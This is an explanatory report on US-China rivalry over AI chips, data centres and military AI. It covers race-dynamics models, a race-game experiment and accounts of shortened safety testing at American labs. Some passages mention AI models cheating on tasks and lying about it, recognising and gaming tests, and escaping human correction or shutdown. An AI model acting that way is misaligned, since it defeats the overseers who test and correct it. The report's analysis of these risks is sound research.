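# US-China Competition in Chips, Cloud Computing and Military AI as a Driver of AI Risk

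## What are the United States and China competing over, and how could that raise AI risk?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. They compete over the chips that AI runs on, the data centres where companies house those chips and rent them out, and the military uses of AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), an assessment for the bank's clients, treats AI leadership as a contest between only these two countries and describes the US lead as narrower and more fragile than most people assume.

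Companies and governments that fear falling behind their rivals may take more risks with a technology they only partly understand. Researchers call this tendency race dynamics. People disagree about how strongly it affects the United States and China, and some of the strongest supporters of an American lead want it for safety reasons.

### From the chip to the user

An American company training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) in late 2026 depends first on a chip design, most likely from Nvidia in California. Nvidia designs AI chips (also called accelerators), which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and pays other firms to make them. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

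Chinese developers have a harder choice of chips, because American export controls (laws that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence) keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing steers buyers towards domestic ones. The strongest domestic supplier is Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, which makes the Ascend line. Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Before 2023 Nvidia had 90% or more, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's evidence to a committee of Congress. Huawei's Eric Xu has gone further than IDC, saying that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but he conceded in the same remarks,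 relayed in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, that Chinese chips are less powerful and that Huawei cannot make enough of them. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still placed the company behind Nvidia's top products. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many weaker chips into one large system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

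Nvidia reported that customers with head offices in China supplied about 8% of its revenue between May and July 2026, as Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted. Yet it also reported that shipments to China of the H200, a powerful older chip that Washington now lets Nvidia sell there, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue that quarter. Other products may explain some of the gap, as may chips that Chinese companies buy for use in other countries.

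A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make it. Chipmakers print circuits onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by shining patterned light on it, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). China cannot buy them, but it buys many of ASML's older machines. It accounted for 23% of the company's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who thinks a serious Chinese competitor is "still a very, very long way" off. Fouquet has a commercial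 interest in that view, but Chan's is similar. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype EUV machine and that commercial use is probably years away.

The factory itself, for the American model, belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," a market analyst told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Huawei's chips are the exception, because American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. It relies on Chinese factories instead, chiefly those of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. The two manufacturers are of very different sizes. TSMC took in $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and SMIC $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit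 more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. (Both also make chips that have nothing to do with AI, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

TSMC's manufacturing technology is also more advanced than SMIC's. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC already sells 2-nanometre production, while SMIC's best process is in the 7-nanometre class, with the 5- and 3-nanometre generations in between. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports, based on a dismantled Huawei phone processor, that SMIC now packs circuits more densely but still trails its foreign peers badly on efficiency. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times to get fine detail, and more of its chips come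 out faulty. The American lead is vulnerable too, because although TSMC is building plants in Arizona, that lead still depends on factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, its South Korean rival Samsung had 33%, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The United States has barred HBM exports to China since December 2024. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has 9% of the world market for ordinary memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but does not yet make HBM in volume. Tom's Hardware's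 *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's trial output works, against about 70% at SK hynix. In April, Chan named factory capacity as China's main bottleneck, but memory may now be an equal constraint.

The American advantage is easiest to see in data centres, where finished chips are put to use. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's compute, the chip capacity available to train or run AI models, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A later Epoch AI estimate, reported in the Taiwanese press in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the United States 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%, although it has 18% of the chips by number, because many of its chips are weak.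 Epoch AI works largely from customs records, which are poor at detecting smuggled goods, so China's true share could be somewhat higher. China has three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres, running or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Spending explains part of the gap. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. China has the advantage in electricity, and JPMorganChase expects that advantage to grow.

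Many developers rent chips by the hour rather than owning a data centre. They rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Customers can use chips in another country over the internet, which is called remote access, so blocking chip shipments to a country does not necessarily stop developers there from using the chips.

American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while many Chinese companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Chan judged the best Chinese models to be several months or more behind the American frontier, but found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Armed forces also use AI. A model that summarises documents for a law firm can summarise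 intercepted messages for an intelligence officer, and related systems can plan supply routes, look for flaws in an enemy's software or guide an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), both want these abilities.

### Training, running and testing a model

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and after each error the training software adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs that must run. Training can occupy many thousands of AI chips for months. Running the trained model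 takes very little compute per answer, but people ask for a great many answers, and a task that takes the model hours uses far more compute than a typical answer. More compute therefore allows larger training runs, more copies of the model running at once, and more experiments, including experiments on safety.

Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line, and no one can yet reliably infer it from the model's parameters, so developers have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Safety testing covers three kinds of check, done before or during a model's use. Testers look for dangerous abilities, for example by asking the model to break into a mock company network or to correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. They look for unintended behaviour, for instance by giving the model a task that it can finish only by cheating and seeing whether it cheats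 and then lies about it. They also test the safeguards by trying to persuade the model to give help that it should refuse.

Companies do much of the testing themselves, and outside groups and government bodies do some, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. After a bad result, the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and then the tests start again, which takes up much of the time. A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems, because testers can miss an ability that a patient user later finds. A company can still correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that others have already copied.

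### What could go wrong

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic produced a model, Mythos, that could find software flaws that human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. JPMorganChase saw this as a gain for defenders but also as a potential cyber weapon, and expected China to develop something comparable.

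In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system fails, or works as designed in a situation its designers never considered, as when a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. In a loss of human control, the system may work very well, but it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down in time. This danger grows as the system becomes more capable and people delegate more to it.

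Escalation occurs when a dispute between states moves from threats to force. This could happen because an AI system gives a false warning, or because machines on both sides act faster than officials can contact each other. Misuse can also lead to escalation, for example if someone uses a stolen model in a cyberattack and the victim blames the wrong government.

### Competition, race, arms race, security dilemma

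People who write about the United States and China use "race" loosely for different kinds of competition, and the kind determines how much a country loses by delaying. In ordinary competition, such as that between phone makers, a company that comes second this year loses sales but can try again next year. In a race with a finishing line, the winner's advantage becomes permanent past some point, and second place is worth little.

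If the United States and China are in an AI race, the finish line is usually taken to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all kinds of mental work. JPMorganChase traced the Biden administration's chip restrictions to an assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. The bank says policy under Trump rests on no single assumption of that kind, although American strategy still relies on having the most capable models. China is betting instead on the wide adoption of cheap, good-enough models in factories, hospitals and government offices, at home and abroad. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, but acknowledged that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it. The United States may therefore be racing towards a goal that China's government is not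 pursuing.

In an arms race, two states build up their military forces in response to each other, and this can go on for decades with no set end point. An arms race can start even between states that don't want to fight, through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Chips may be an example. The United States restricts China's access to them to keep the PLA from getting stronger. China sees that a foreign government can cut off its supply and invests heavily in its own chip industry, which the United States then sees as another reason for restrictions.

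### Five routes from rivalry to risk

There are five main ways in which the rivalry could make AI more dangerous.

1. Developers could spend less time on testing. A company that expects a rival's model next month may cut a test short, or release its own model with a known fault.
2. They could spend less money and compute on safety. Chips that are busy with a safety experiment are not training the next model, and the same goes for the engineers.
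3. Governments could weaken the rules, or never pass them, on the ground that the other country's companies would not have to obey them.
4. Companies and governments could share less safety information. A warning about a flaw may show a rival where to attack, and a method for making a model more reliable may also make it more useful. Officials may forbid the contact altogether.
5. Conflict could become more likely. A government that expects the other side to pull permanently ahead may prefer to act early, and armed forces in a hurry may field systems before they know how those systems fail.

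American companies compete fiercely with one another, so they would face pressure to cut testing time and safety budgets even without a foreign rival. How much competition with China adds to that pressure is a separate question.

The counterargument is that a lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in model capability, gives the leader time to be careful. A developer nine months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and repairs and still release first, while a developer level with its rival would fall behind if it paused for a week. On this view, the danger comes from a close contest, and measures that hold China back, especially export controls, are a form of safety policy.

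## Why would a race make developers less careful?

Economists and philosophers have modeled when a rival makes a developer careless and when a lead makes it careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which both happen, and researchers have since extended or disputed it in several later models. These models cannot measure how large the danger is, but they help identify which facts about the United States and China would make it larger or smaller.

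### The lead and the cost of losing

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

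In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much it hurts to lose. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its safety level is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ. The second team gains by overtaking if s − Δ is more than (1 − e) × s, which is true when s is more than Δ/e. So the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to Δ/e, or with complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

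If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stands back and at best 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher safety level of 0.6, the second team would expect 0.3 from standing back and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, and the leader would lose the race. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

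Some people want a bigger American lead over China, which would raise Δ, and others want better relations, which would lower e. Either change alone would raise the leader's safety level in this formula. But a policy that raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce the safety level from 0.4 to 0.33. The formula cannot show whether any real policy does that, because nobody has measured enmity, and a lead of 0.2 does not translate into a number of months.

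Enmity depends partly on what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team values those causes as much as its own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. The leader with a lead of 0.2 could then return to a safety level of 0.4. Companies could write this promise into a contract. Two governments could also make it, but no court could force the winner to keep it.

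The model makes some severe simplifications. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a reckless team in second place harms nobody. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and cannot react to what the other teams do.

### How many competitors are too many?

In the same model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, enmity is 1 and all capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

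Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, more of it goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

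In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but does not always make it more dangerous, so restricting chips could slow AI down without making it safer. When there are only a few competitors, a firm with more resources can do more safety work as well as move faster, and a firm that loses resources may cut its safety work first.

However, a small change in the setup reverses the result on the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears with just two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists who built the AGI model, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. The claim that a Chinese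 competitor makes matters worse simply because it is one more competitor is therefore poorly supported. If the American companies are already racing each other, the effect of adding Chinese ones depends on how close they are and how much the Americans mind losing to them in particular.

### When rivals can react to each other

Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed that is slower than racing. There is no risk while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

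In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms are pacing if both advance at speed g, right along the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh ask when racing or pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The answer depends on the effective hazard, roughly the risk of disaster per unit of time when both firms race.

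- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible and the firms race. The cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms enjoy when they race together instead of pacing. When the risk is smaller than that, racing is worth it even for two firms that trust each other completely.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. This cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down against a rival that never does. When the risk is larger, even a firm with such a rival does better to slow down for a while.
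- In between, both are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects the other to race.

For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and g be one half, which makes the cutoffs 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer pacing. One firm has a small lead, but its rival will race whatever happens. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader (per unit of its initial profits) and slowing down first is worth 0.3396, about 1.5% less, so the leader races.

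So in the middle range, whether each side is better off racing depends on what it expects the other to do. This makes the race a problem of trust, and a credible reason to expect restraint could be enough to produce it. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the risk is higher and firms care more about the future. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

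The firms in this model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, so a risk they treat as low may be terrible for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies the same problem under a harsher rule, by which a firm that stops developing can never start again. It begins with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the model, two rational firms that see each other's decisions instantly do stop. They go further than a monopolist would, but never past the point at which a firm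 would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, this limit can disappear. Neither firm wants to stop first and go unnoticed, and in some equilibria both carry on until disaster is certain.

### Is it safer to know how close the rival is?

The models lead to opposite conclusions about whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

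A team that doesn't know where it stands must choose one safety level for every possible situation. A small cut in safety probably won't change who wins, but it makes any win more dangerous, so the cut has little benefit. When capabilities are public, the second team knows exactly how large a cut would put it ahead, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. In a very close race, the leader ends up with almost no safety.

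The result depends on the model's assumptions. Even in the original model, when enmity is low and capability matters little, making everything public can be safer than letting each team know only about itself. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states instead of generic teams and relaxed the rule that the slightest advantage wins. They found that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. A close race is most dangerous when a small advantage in performance largely determines the winner. When luck plays a large part, states gain less from slightly reducing safety, and the benefit of learning that the race is lopsided becomes more important.

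In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms are in more danger when they cannot see each other's work. In one version, a firm's new capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. Pacing fails even with a very short delay if the effective hazard is low, and works with any delay if the hazard is high. In between, it works only up to a maximum delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow its internal work, which would benefit the firm by making its restraint believable.

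The two results differ because teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues get the information before a single, final choice, so they can use it only to judge how hard they need to push. In the pacing model, rivals can respond to each other, so a firm that expects to be caught cheating has less reason to cheat. Knowing how close a rival is can therefore be harmful, while knowing whether it is keeping its word can help. Unfortunately, AI companies can now see from published test scores how close their rivals' released models are, but the strongest models can stay hidden inside the companies for months.

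More openness about firms' behaviour can sometimes make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait instead of stopping first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

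### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the boldest numerical claims. It models the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

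These are scenario calculations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the three companies race at that speed. The model calculates what the same companies would do under a common rule. They would nearly stop making models more capable, putting 0.06% of their compute into it instead of 50%. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would do much less, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

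The reason for the gap is more plausible than its size. A company that slows down by a month reduces the danger for everyone, but it alone gets its profits later and becomes less likely to win the market. Under a rule that binds every company, an extra month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company needs a reduction of at least 8.3 points to accept the same delay, and 7.5 of those points come from the fear of losing the market to a rival.

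One company acting alone does not achieve much. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect, because the companies respond by putting more into research. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the risk drops to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

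These results depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is lowered to 25%, the common rule still helps, reducing it to about 4%. But below about 12%, the calibration breaks down, and no amount of competition makes the companies choose the speed that Gan assumed. Gan acknowledges that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but replies that the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than those general estimates. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

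### What changes when the players are states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the logic carries over, but a government can impose Gan's common rule on all its companies, and nobody can impose it on two governments. They would need a treaty that each wanted to keep. States also have more at stake, because a company that loses the race only loses a market, while a state may fear military domination by the winner. But a state also has more reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would lose its population and not just profits.

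That last point underlies an argument that self-interest could push both countries towards a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The original race model treats losing to a hated rival as, at worst, equal to a disaster. Roussel and colleagues let the disaster be much worse than losing, which is surely right if it means human extinction. They call the harm from a disaster C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Even a state certain to win would then value the race at only 0.85 − 0.15 × C. This value is negative once C passes about 5.7, and the state would then prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

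Four situations can result, depending on C, the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

| Situation | What each state does | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both see catastrophe as extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat |
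| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | The fear of losing outweighs the fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are level |

A moratorium is therefore possible without any goodwill, but Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for one looks small at the moment. They cite open letters, expert statements and opinion polls as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. Most of that evidence concerns researchers and the public, however, while the model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. The result also depends heavily on treating the choice as all or nothing, when a government could slow down a little or demand more tests without pausing. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. By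 contrast, a model of states from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that the incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

Whether an American lead is safe depends partly on whether the laggard races. In the original model a laggard is harmless, because only the winner's system can go wrong. That is doubtful between states, since a country that is behind can still put a badly tested system into its armed forces. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studied when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile, the laggard can't be relied on to hold back. A laggard may also wait out of self-interest. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026)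 found that firms sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a large first-mover advantage can still lead to premature release.

A follower can also learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country that pauses alone therefore has more time than its lead suggests, although a follower with the leader's compute would catch up in only 4.4 months.

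Some domestic safety rules could increase the danger worldwide. In Gan's scenario, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff and lets a less careful follower catch up. This result formalizes the complaint that American rules would only help China. It depends heavily on the follower learning about safety at half the leader's speed, a figure Gan assumed rather than measured.

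If both countries pause, each gains in safety without losing its position, but either could cheat. An agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs less than either country gains from the deal. The agreement gets harder to sustain every month because both countries keep adding chips while their models stand still, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and the other would have less time to react. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six months after two years, and the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Even 32 months is well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed. Gan counts only the money and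 effort that monitoring takes, and leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might see, which for two rival powers could be the greater loss.

Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that safety work slows development. This is plausible for a test that delays a release, but less so for work that makes a model more reliable, which customers and generals also want. If safety helps a product win, competition could encourage it. In most of the models, the players also agree on how dangerous the technology is. If American leaders thought the risk was high and Chinese leaders thought it was negligible, or the reverse, the less worried side would have a reason to race whatever the other side did.

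### An experiment with 338 people

People do not always behave as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds.

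Every Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, which a player reached by choosing Unsafe in every round. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, including the prize, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In that follow-up study, language models played the same game and chose more extreme strategies than people did.

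Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not. Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups, including the 90% group.

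The clearest pattern, which the researchers had not set out to test, was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. This held in every version of the analysis, and in the fullest versions an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9. That fits the pacing model's middle range, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. It also suggests that a visible act of carelessness by one side could spread to the other, at least in a game like this.

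The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead seemed less likely to choose Unsafe than players who were behind, but this result was also exploratory and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The effect was barely statistically significant when they accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when they left it out (p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round.

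The experiment could not show that competition makes people careless, because nobody played the same game alone for comparison. An Unsafe player endangered only their own earnings, whereas the race models are mostly about disasters that harm everyone. The participants were also individuals playing for small stakes, without the engineers, lawyers, regulators and intelligence reports that influence decisions in a company or government.

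## Has competition shortened safety testing at American AI companies?

People who test AI models for OpenAI and other companies have told journalists that they now get days for work that used to take weeks or months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replies that automation has made testing faster. The evidence is limited to testimony because no company appears to have published records that would confirm or refute this. There is firmer evidence that rivals affect safety in another way, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have written policies under which their safety requirements can depend on what other developers do.

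### What testers told journalists

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (summarized in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but gave testers only days for o3, its new model in the spring of 2025 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called this "reckless" and said it was a time for more caution (repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

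The complaints were also about how the models were tested. Someone who wanted to build a biological weapon might train a model further on specialist material to get more help from it, so a realistic test has to include that training. This takes custom data, outside experts and time. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such training only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends, and then released a later version.

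OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI did not deny in the published accounts that the tests had become shorter.

Eight insiders said OpenAI had cut the time it gives to safety testing, and their account is hard to dismiss. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles repeated the story, but they add no independent confirmation because they rely on the same eight people. The insiders blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI, which are all American companies. The models in question are long out of date, so the account is evidence about early 2025, not current practice.

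In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. He said evaluators have to "stay on their good side". That dependence probably makes testers reluctant to complain by name, which is one reason so much of the evidence is anonymous.

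Some of the testing difficulties in the Axios article would exist even without the race to market that it describes among American companies. Better models need harder tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a cybersecurity test built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Knowledge of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Models have also begun to recognise tests and cheat on them. The testimony is therefore fairly good evidence that some testers have less time, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause.

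### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company policies are better evidence than anonymous remarks because anyone can read them and compare versions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied pausing if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment.

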